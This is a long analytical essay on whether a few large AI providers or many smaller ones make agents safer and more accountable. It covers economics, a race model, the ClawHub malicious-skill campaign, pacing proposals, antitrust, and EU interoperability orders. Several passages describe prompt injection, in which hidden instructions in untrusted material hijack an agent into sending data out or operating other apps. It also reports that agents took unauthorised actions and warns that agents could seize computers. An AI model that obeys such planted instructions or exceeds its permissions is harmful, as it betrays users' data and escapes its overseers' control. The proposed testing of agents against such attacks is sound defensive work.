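Funding for AI agents is also uncertain. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received.

That ratio doesn't tell us how far below cost OpenAI sells its agents. The $20.9 billion it spent includes research, training and staff, as well as the cost of answering people who pay nothing. A company can make money on each task it sells and still lose money overall. Whether growth can cure the losses depends on how much of the spending rises with use. If running costs stay in proportion to revenue and other costs stay fixed, the company breaks even when

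revenue = other costs / (1 − running costs per dollar of revenue)

The division of costs below is hypothetical, but each row adds up to the reported total.

| Running costs per quarter | Other costs per quarter | Quarterly revenue needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $16.9 billion | $28 billion |
| $6 billion | $14.9 billion | $37 billion |
| $8 billion | $12.9 billion | $65 billion |
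| $10 billion or more | at most $10.9 billion | impossible at current prices and costs |

In the first three cases, OpenAI could stop losing money by growing or by spending less on research. In the last, it would have to charge more, serve fewer free users or make its models cheaper to run. Fast-growing companies often lose money for years, and Amazon made no annual profit until 2003. Investors may be right to expect OpenAI to become profitable too, but customers who build on today's prices are also relying on that. A start-up that spends 30 cents of each dollar of sales on a model would spend 63 cents if its provider had costs of $2.09 per dollar of revenue and raised prices enough to cover them.

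No provider of OpenAI's size has failed, so we can only reason about what would follow. A failed provider's models would probably not vanish, since they would be among its most valuable assets. If they earned more than they cost to run, a buyer or a court-appointed manager would have reason to keep them running. If they didn't, the new owner might raise prices, drop less profitable products or switch models off. Companies that had adapted a model to their own work could lose the adapted version, because they usually cannot take a closed model elsewhere.

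The damage would reach beyond customers to publishers, which would lose licence income, and to cloud companies, which would lose a large buyer of computing power. Investors might also stop funding other unprofitable providers, so a customer's backup could get into trouble at the same time as its main supplier. The most likely buyers of a failed provider would be large technology companies with profits from other businesses, so a failure could leave the market more concentrated. Open-weight models already on customers' machines would keep working, but somebody would still have to pay to train their successors.

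### The rise and decline of small agent platforms

Small agent platforms are cheaper to run, but they may not last either. In early 2026, many people ran agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program, and let them post on websites made for agents. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) followed these sites for a month. The largest, Moltbook, opened in late January and soon had 167,963 registered agents but only 23,980 posts, so at most one agent in seven had started a discussion.

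More than 130 platforms appeared within weeks, and at least 40% soon stopped working. Some left only an empty page or a web address for sale. Several were marketplaces where agents could trade or offer services, but total sales were effectively zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents created almost no demand of their own, and that any value came from things people wanted done. One operator's agent had registered on all the platforms, and in its posts it distinguished sites where participants replied to one another, which tended to survive, from sites that only collected submissions.

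This fits a market that is easy to enter and hard to grow in, but one case is weak evidence. A single researcher coded the observations, and the team ran agents on the platforms it studied. Some posts may have come from people. Most of these sites were quick experiments that cost little to start or abandon, so we can infer almost nothing from their closure about businesses with paying customers. Chen and colleagues also had no comparison group. New websites often close whether or not agents use them, and the study doesn't link the closures to the power of large providers. A better test would follow small agent businesses for several years, compare them with other software start-ups of the same age, and record why each closed.

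## Are a few providers easier to oversee than many?

The small agent platforms of early 2026 appeared faster than any regulator could have inspected them. Three large providers would be easier to inspect, but they may also be harder to stand up to than thirty smaller companies. People who worry about the same dangers therefore disagree about whether concentration helps.

### The case for few

Few people have the skills to examine an advanced AI model. A country with 60 of them could assign 20 to each of three providers, but only two to each of thirty. A large provider can also correct every copy of its model at once.

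Safety work costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion, so large companies can afford more of it. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, points out that testing and audits require dedicated teams, which a company with 40 employees cannot build. A company with few competitors can also delay a release for more tests without losing its customers.

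Finally, a few companies can more easily agree to slow down than many can. Each has to trust that the others will not use the pause to overtake it, and three companies form only three pairs of rivals, whereas thirty form 435. A single company's refusal to join may also be enough to make the rest abandon the pause.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the worry about overtaking mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by skimping on safety. Skimping can easily decide the race when µ is small, but capability usually decides it when µ is large.

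The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The teams do not care who wins if e is 0, and each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, because s − s(1 − e) = se. The team therefore gains εse/µ. But if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

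se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The probability of a disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Since e and n appear only as a product, halving the enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. If µ is 1, ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 face the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1.

The teams' safety choices also depend on what they know about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. It can raise s to Δ/e, also capped at 1, before the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake it by taking more risk.

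With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Reducing enmity between teams never raises the risk. The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring kinds of research where recklessness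 gains little.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything. Real providers release new models every few months, and one that falls behind can catch up. A company that expects another chance has less reason to take risks to win the current round.

The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one commenter suggested that teams may have to make an AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. The same commenter proposed adding a government regulator, which the model lacks. The model also leaves out courts and customers, so a reckless team faces no penalty other than the disaster itself.

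These assumptions make the race look more dangerous than it may be, but the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter makes it look safer, because it means a careless team that loses does no harm. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions without either company having won such a race. If every careless developer can cause an accident, each additional one adds danger, even when it is far behind the leaders.

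The model counts only teams that are trying to build the first powerful AI. A thousand start-ups building AI travel agents on rented models would leave n, the number of teams, unchanged. A government would raise it by funding a new national laboratory to compete with the leading ones. The model is therefore an argument against having more developers of the most advanced AI models, and has little bearing on competition among companies that use them.

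### The case for many

A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the companies it supervises. Three large companies can each gain a great deal by weakening a rule, and they employ many of the experts the regulator needs. Rivals with different interests are more likely to expose one another's bad arguments. However, having many companies doesn't by itself prevent capture, since small ones can lobby together. Chen reports that more than 900 companies lobby on AI policy in the United States.

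A regulator may also hesitate to stop a company that many people depend on. The June order against Anthropic barely tested this, because few customers depended on the new models yet. If thirty providers shared the market, stopping one would disrupt far fewer people, and the others could take on its customers.

Competition also lets people reward good conduct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who had joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down that this was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on rivals, because recruits and customers cannot punish a company if they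 have nowhere else to go. They also need to know what the company did wrong, and OpenAI was slow to disclose this after the Medicare breach.

Outsiders can supply some of that knowledge. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's competitors, found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. A company that controlled the whole market would have no competitors looking for its mistakes.

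The EU's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, while also proposing limits on AI.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, questions whether large companies spend their money on the right kind of safety. In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, Myers West (2026) writes that much of the technology industry came to rely on companies such as Google and Apple for security. This made sense because security needs scarce engineers and expensive infrastructure, and it worked well enough for many security specialists.

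But the companies protected what helped them sell products. They made online payments secure while collecting as much personal data as they could for advertising. They were also unreliable supporters of shared open-source software. After researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL code that protects web traffic, technology companies paid for maintenance through a joint fund. Myers West argues that companies gave such money in emergencies and never steadily enough.

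She expects agents to make this conflict worse. Agents are useful because they can read private data and act without asking, which are powers a careful security engineer would want to restrict. A company that has invested heavily in agents therefore has a reason to give them too much access, however many engineers it employs. Open models with documented data and code would let outsiders check more, although nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its code.

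This argument weakens the claim that rich companies will be safe, but it doesn't show that small ones would be safer. Myers West herself warns against treating openness as a shortcut. She wants agents tested before and after release, independently of the companies that sell them, with real penalties for companies that fall short.

### OpenClaw's marketplace

OpenClaw, the open-source program behind many of the agent platforms of early 2026, shows what can go wrong when nobody checks. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. In late January it added ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone could publish add-ons, known as skills. According to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, the project did not require a review of submitted code and had no security response team.

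Attackers used this openness in a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc. When Koi Security first audited ClawHub, it found that 341 of 2,857 skills, or about 12%, were malicious. The total reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. Someone who installed five skills at random from those 2,857 would have had a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.88<sup>5</sup>). People do not choose at random, so the real risk may have been higher or lower, depending on how well the attackers promoted their skills.

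A bad add-on can do more damage in an agent than in most phone apps. OpenClaw could read files, run commands and send messages on its user's computer. An agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted material and can contact the outside world may follow an instruction hidden in that material and send the data to an attacker.

Apple and Google review apps before listing them in their app stores. Reviewers make mistakes, but an attacker has to get past them, and the store's owner can remove a bad app for everyone. The owner can also reject a competitor's app, charge high fees or delay an update that users want. ClawHub's lack of such controls helped OpenClaw grow quickly. By late April more than 1,800 people had contributed to it, and more than 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it.

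The openness also helped people respond. Koi Security could inspect the marketplace without working for it, and developers made more than 50 variants of OpenClaw. Li and colleagues found that these variants mostly changed the program's security, how it carries out tasks and where it runs. This is some evidence that developers can repair an open project, though a safer variant did not help people who had already installed a malicious skill.

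The ClawHub case is weaker evidence for having few providers than it first appears, because ClawHub was itself a central marketplace and failed by accepting submissions without checking them. A marketplace could stay open to every developer and still require approval from one of several independent reviewers. That would cost money and slow publication, but it would not let a single company decide which add-ons people can use.

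### Proposals to slow down

In September 2026, the leaders of several rival companies said that AI was advancing too fast. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. A few days later, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed, according to Chen.

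*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face convinced Amodei that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He worries that such a group could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei sees unreleased models, but he offers no calculation to support this forecast.

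Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he does not want to stop development. In November he added five principles for a law, including limits on how far AI can improve itself without people.

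On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if they could no longer understand it.

Any such limit needs a measure of ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid a company from going below a certain perplexity until it had met a safety condition.

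Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could keep making its models more capable there without crossing the limit.

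Publishing such figures has another drawback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The race model suggests that this could be dangerous. With five teams and µ at 6, making capabilities public raises the risk from 0.5% to 18.7%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions. With µ at 1, it lowers the risk slightly. But the model does not include agreements between teams, and companies cannot enforce a limit without knowing how capable one another's models are. Publishing the figures is therefore more useful and less risky if a binding agreement follows.

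### Safety agreements and competition law

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so a joint promise to delay better models could look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of a pact to slow development, according to a newsletter article by Hetzscholdt (2026). No court has yet established whether the pact existed.

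AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration accused the companies of wanting a barrier against competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another senior US official was more open in September, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety agreements before judging them.

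The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. US courts judge many agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether this was enough. Most of those who replied opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

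Sharing information about a new attack is probably easy to defend on these terms. An agreement to slow development is harder to defend, because its purpose is to reduce competition. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts could accept safety as a reason for such an agreement, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case about professional engineers. The engineers' association had argued that competitive bidding would lower prices and lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to let it ban the practice.

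Some lawyers therefore want clearer rules. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) considers private standards that companies would have to meet before releasing a product. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, believes existing law can deal with dangerous AI products, but Hovenkamp objects that such enforcement comes only after the harm.

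### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics find it suspicious that the companies asking for a slowdown are the ones leading. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company was winning it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei's own essay partly supports these critics by saying that a coordinated slowdown would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

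Whether a slowdown helps the leaders depends on its design. Suppose one company's models score 100 and a rival's score 80. If an agreement lets each improve by at most 10 points a year, the rival can't catch up as long as the leader improves by the full 10. If the agreement instead sets a shared ceiling of 105, the leader can gain only five more points, and the rival can close the whole gap. A ceiling like the one Altman and Brockman propose could therefore make the most advanced models more alike, although the leaders would still have their users, data and places on people's phones.

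Requiring an expensive audit for every model would hurt small companies most, whereas requiring one only for the most capable models would fall mainly on companies that can pay. According to Chen, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general has urged Congress to pass safety and transparency rules that do not shield leading companies from competition. Their request suggests a reasonable way to test the leading companies' sincerity, by asking whether they would accept limits set by a public body that also listens to their smaller competitors.

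### Counting developers and overseers separately

Much of the argument for having few providers is that inspectors are scarce, and much of the argument for having many is that relying on a single judge is dangerous. Neither concern requires the number of overseers to match the number of developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several organisations, which would give one developer several overseers. OpenClaw, by contrast, had more than a thousand contributors but nobody assigned to respond to security problems.

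Extra overseers help most if they make different mistakes. If each overseer catches 60% of dangerous faults, three working independently would together catch about 94% (1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup>). The gain would be much smaller if all three used the same AI judge, or saw only the records the company chose to show them. They would also be less useful if the company could replace the ones who criticised it.

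Having few developers makes this kind of overlapping inspection practical. The 60 inspectors could form four separate teams of five for each of three companies, but not for each of thirty. But extra inspectors do not make a provider easier to shut down. Even if all four teams reported the same serious fault, a government might hesitate to shut down a service with a billion users when the other two providers lacked the computers to serve them.

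## Which rules could keep the market open?

A government could shut down a faulty provider more easily if the provider's customers could switch to another. Four kinds of rule could help. Access rules require the owner of a phone system or messaging app to let in rival agents. Portability rules let users take their histories and settings to another agent. Open standards let agents from any company work with the same shops and tools. Ownership rules limit what one company may buy or run. None of these addresses every cause of concentration.

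| Cause of concentration | Rule most likely to reach it |
|---|---|
| Built-in agents have deeper access to phones and apps | Access |
| Built-in agents come preinstalled or as the default | Separation of agents from other services |
| Google has search data that rivals lack | Access to data |
| Users' histories stay with their old agent | Portability |
| Shops and tools need a separate connection for each agent | Open standards |
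| Large companies buy rivals or stakes in them | Merger control |
| Agents need expensive computers | None directly, though public investment could pay for some |

### The EU's Android order

The Digital Markets Act requires Google to let outside developers use the same Android features as its own services, free of charge. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued a decision on how this applies to AI agents. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists eleven features that Google must open. Six will be open to any outside app, and Google may set conditions for the other five.

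| Feature | What a rival agent could do | Conditions allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button | Start when the user holds the button down | No |
| Wake word | Start when the user says a chosen phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Ambient data | Follow the microphone, camera, screen and speakers in real time | No |
| Google's on-device models | Use AI models already on the phone | No |
| Other on-device models | Install its own models and run them on the same terms as Google's | No |
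| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |
| Central app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that an app offers, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate an app by imitating the user's taps | Yes |
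| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |

To help the traveller with the cancelled flight, an agent on her phone has to hear her request, find the booking in her email and operate the airline's app. If it can do only two of these, she has to do the third herself or use Gemini, which today has almost exclusive use of many of the features these steps require.

Google must open the features on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and it can't require a rival to be the phone's default agent to use them. When Google adds a function to one of the eleven features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several agents listen for their own wake words at once. For the five features with conditions, it must publish draft terms by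 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. From then on, it must answer each application within four weeks.

The order has not changed any phones yet, so nobody knows how many users rivals will gain. It also still lets manufacturers preinstall an agent and sell the default position, which gives that agent a large advantage. A rival could match Gemini's abilities and still depend on users to find and install it.

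According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), a parallel order requires Google to start sharing anonymised search data with competing search engines in January 2027, at a price set by a formula. AI chatbots that can search the web qualify for the data, which could help a small provider whose agent needs current information. However, Google may first assess whether sharing data with a particular company would create serious security or privacy risks.

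Both orders are legally binding, but the procedure that produced them only specifies how Google should comply. The Commission would have to open a separate case to fine Google for not complying.

### Would open phones be less safe?

Google says the Android order will put people in danger. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who head Android security, write that the order would open continuous access to a phone's microphone and screen to unvetted apps, and that malware authors want this access. They also warn that hidden instructions could hijack an agent and make it use screen automation to open the user's other apps and act in them.

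Kleidermacher and Liderman object to two parts of the certification scheme for the five restricted features. The first lets users bypass certification for an app of their choice, which a scammer could talk someone into doing. The second lets independent certifiers approve an agent without Google's review. Google wants the final decision on approving, suspending and removing agents, because it sees attacks across the whole system and is accountable for the phone's safety.

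Twelve security specialists signed the article. Several work for companies that test or certify products and may gain from stricter certification, but they also know the attacks well. Unchecked software is a real danger, as the first audit of OpenClaw's marketplace showed when it found that about one add-on in eight was malicious. But the order does not allow secret recording, because rivals get access to the microphone and screen under the same rules on consent and awareness as Google. The dispute is therefore largely about whether users can judge whom to trust.

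Other critics think the order leaves Google with too much power. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that the five restricted features include those a rival needs most, because they let an agent understand what the user is doing and act on it. Google writes the terms of certification, approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend a rival temporarily if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users.

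Some of the conditions are also vague, such as the requirement that an agent be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Deciding whether an agent meets that condition takes judgement, unlike checking whether an app has permission to read a calendar, and Google will often be the first to decide. Wolters Kluwer contrasts this with an earlier decision about Apple, in which the Commission refused to let the gatekeeper choose who could benefit. It also criticises the Commission for no longer requiring Google to publish most of its progress reports, which rivals could have used to spot problems early.

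*Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) proposes a way to test Google's objection. Suppose an agent has to rearrange a meeting. Testers could send it an invitation with hidden instructions, try to make it pass data to an unapproved service, or withdraw its permission to read the calendar. Google's own agent, Gemini, would take the same tests wherever it has comparable abilities, and independent certifiers and the Commission would see the detailed results. Google could hardly use rivals' failures to keep them out if Gemini failed as often, but there would be good reason to exclude a rival that failed where Gemini passed.

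The order already requires Google's services to meet the same conditions as their rivals. Common tests would show whether they do, if testers run enough of them. An agent that obeys 1% of hidden instructions has a 37% chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row (0.99<sup>100</sup>), even though a 1% failure rate is high for an agent on millions of phones. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 tests. Attackers also develop new methods, so an agent that passes may need testing again three months later.

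Common tests would also have to cover agents' access to the microphone and screen, for which the order requires no certification. The Commission declined Google's request to restrict these features but left the company free to ask again. Bologa notes that a user may understand why an agent needs to hear a conversation but be unable to tell whether it will keep the recording safe.

Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul all or part of the order, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. An appeal does not pause an EU decision unless the court says so, so Google still has to publish its draft terms in February.

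Access rules can also delay new products. In June, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for postponing its new Siri in the EU. According to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*, Apple said it had offered rival agents a secure way to use the same functions, but the Commission had rejected it. The Commission replied that the delay was Apple's choice and that the company had only asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Either way, people in the EU have to wait, and a company can use the delay to pressure regulators.

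### WhatsApp's closed door

Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp. The assistants used the WhatsApp Business API, which airlines and shops also use to answer customers. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its terms in October 2025 to ban other companies' general-purpose assistants. When the ban took effect for existing services on 15 January, only Meta AI remained.

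Italy's competition authority made Meta suspend the ban there. Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* reports that Meta then announced it would charge about 5.7 euro cents per reply from 16 February. In March, Meta offered rivals similar terms elsewhere in Europe. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* puts the charge at 4.90 to 13.23 cents per message, depending on the country.

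These small amounts add up quickly for an assistant. A person who receives ten replies a day would cost the assistant's maker between €14.70 and €39.69 over 30 days. Most people use such assistants for free, so the maker would have to find that money elsewhere. The EU's competition chief concluded in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) that the fee kept rivals out as effectively as the ban had.

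Meta made other offers in May. The Next Web's *Meta offers rival AI chatbots a limited free pass into WhatsApp* describes free access up to a usage limit, with a fee beyond it. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta also offered a free month. Neither offer satisfied the Commission, which on 9 June gave Meta five working days to restore the free access that rivals had before October 2025.

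The order is an interim measure, which the Commission can use when a company seems to be breaking competition law and could do irreparable damage before an investigation ends. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says this is only the second such order under the current rules. The order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties.

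Poke announced its return to WhatsApp in Europe within two days, according to Ferrari and Crofts (2026) in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*. ChatGPT returned on 13 July, almost six months after the ban, but only in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. The order therefore achieved its immediate purpose of letting rivals back in, though they may not win many users through WhatsApp.

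Meta mainly objects that OpenAI and other giants can now use for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Carrying messages costs money, and a company that must share a service without payment has less reason to improve it. A modest fee might meet this objection. Poke was open to "reasonable" charges but preferred a price per user, which would not rise each time somebody asked a follow-up question. A regulator would then have to decide what fee is reasonable, which is harder than ordering a company to restore its old terms.

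Meta also disputes that assistants need WhatsApp. ChatGPT was still the most popular assistant in May, when it was barred from WhatsApp in most of the world. This suggests that OpenAI can do without WhatsApp, but a small company with no well-known app may depend on it much more. EU courts have traditionally been reluctant to make a dominant company deal with rivals unless those rivals cannot do without its service. The Commission stresses that Meta had built this service for outside companies and had already let rivals use it.

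In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's claims that access was unnecessary and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta had appealed in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The outcome of the appeal is uncertain, and in 2001 the president of the EU's lower court suspended interim measures against IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales.

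The dispute has since reached Britain, where Meta had already launched its own agent, Muse. On 9 December 2026 the UK's competition regulator began investigating whether Meta was breaking the law by blocking rival agents (Associated Press, *Meta faces a UK investigation into restrictions for third-party AI agents*, 2026). The regulator is prepared to impose its own interim measures, according to The News International's *Meta faces UK probe over access for rival AI agents on WhatsApp* (2026).

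The Autorité de la concurrence wants the European Commission to consider bringing cloud marketplaces, where agent makers rent their models, under the Digital Markets Act. Marketplace owners would then have to admit other companies' models and agents and display them on fair terms. This would address a cause of concentration that the Android and WhatsApp orders do not, because marketplaces affect which models a new company can build on before it has any users.

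### What would have to move with the user?

Opening WhatsApp to ChatGPT does little to help someone switch if they have three years of conversations with Meta AI. An agent holds several kinds of information, and some are much harder to move to another agent than others.

The user's history is the simplest part to transfer because it is mostly text, such as past conversations, bookings and instructions, which another agent can read. Transferring it still raises privacy problems, because it may contain messages from friends or colleagues who never agreed to share them with a second company.

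Preferences are harder to transfer, since an agent often infers them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided. European regulators interpret this to include data that a service observes, such as a search history, but not what it infers from that data. If the traveller's old agent worked out that she will pay extra to avoid changing planes, its provider may not have to hand that over. The new agent could perhaps infer it again from her past bookings.

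When the traveller changes providers, it would be safer to transfer a list of her agent's permissions and limits than the digital keys to her accounts. Her airline, for example, can issue a key for one agent alone. If her old provider could pass that key on, a thief who got the exported file might be able to use it too. A list would instead record rules, such as that the agent may spend $200 without asking. She could check the list and approve new keys, and the old agent's keys would stop working.

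She also needs her connected tools. If both agents support the same protocol, the new one may be able to use her calendar and airline connections after she signs in again. But a tool made for one provider's marketplace has no equivalent elsewhere unless somebody builds it.

The Autorité de la concurrence recommends that users be able to switch agents without a significant loss of information or functionality. Functionality is harder to preserve. A text file of every old conversation would keep the traveller's information, but it would not enable her new agent to change a flight. The authority also asks companies that own several services to write technical and contractual terms that let other firms' agents work with those services.

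These recommendations are not binding. The authority would rather start by fully enforcing existing law and issuing guidance, partly because legislation is slow compared with innovation. It wants any new rules to come from the EU. Most companies it consulted also preferred stable rules, which is unsurprising, since established providers have the most to lose from easy switching. Companies will help users switch to their products, as Anthropic and Google did with the import tools they introduced in 2026, but they have much less reason to help users leave.

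Portability could help people benefit sooner from switching to a better agent. Suppose a new agent would save someone ten minutes a week but takes eight hours to set up. She would have to use it for 48 weeks to recover the setup time. If portability cut the setup to one hour, she would break even after six weeks. For a company switching 1,000 employees, the same change would save 7,000 hours of setup.

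Easier switching may not make many people switch, however. Since 2013, a British scheme has moved customers' payments and balances to a new bank within seven working days, yet only about a million of the country's tens of millions of accounts have moved each year. People may be satisfied with their banks or see little difference between them. Portability could also strengthen the largest agents, since people who switch will probably choose famous providers more often than unknown ones. Regulators could partly counter this by requiring only large providers to export data while letting any company receive it.

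Security is the other main objection. An export tool collects years of private information in one place, so someone who breaks into an account could take everything at once. A waiting period and a warning sent to the user's other devices would reduce this danger but would also slow switching.

### Two protocols for shopping

Portable permissions are of little use if the new agent cannot communicate with the airline or shop. Without a common standard, five agents and 1,000 shops would need 5,000 separate connections. A standard would reduce that to 1,005 adaptations, one for each agent and shop. A small agent maker would gain most, because few shops would build a connection just for its customers.

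Two groups of companies launched rival standards for purchases by agents. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with several large retailers.

| At launch | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Universal Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI and Stripe | Google with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart |
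| First major use | Purchases inside ChatGPT | Purchases in Google's AI search and Gemini |
| Scope | Product listings, checkout and payment | Product discovery, checkout and orders after the purchase |
| Control of the specification | OpenAI and Stripe | Google and its partners |
| Licence | Open source | Open source |

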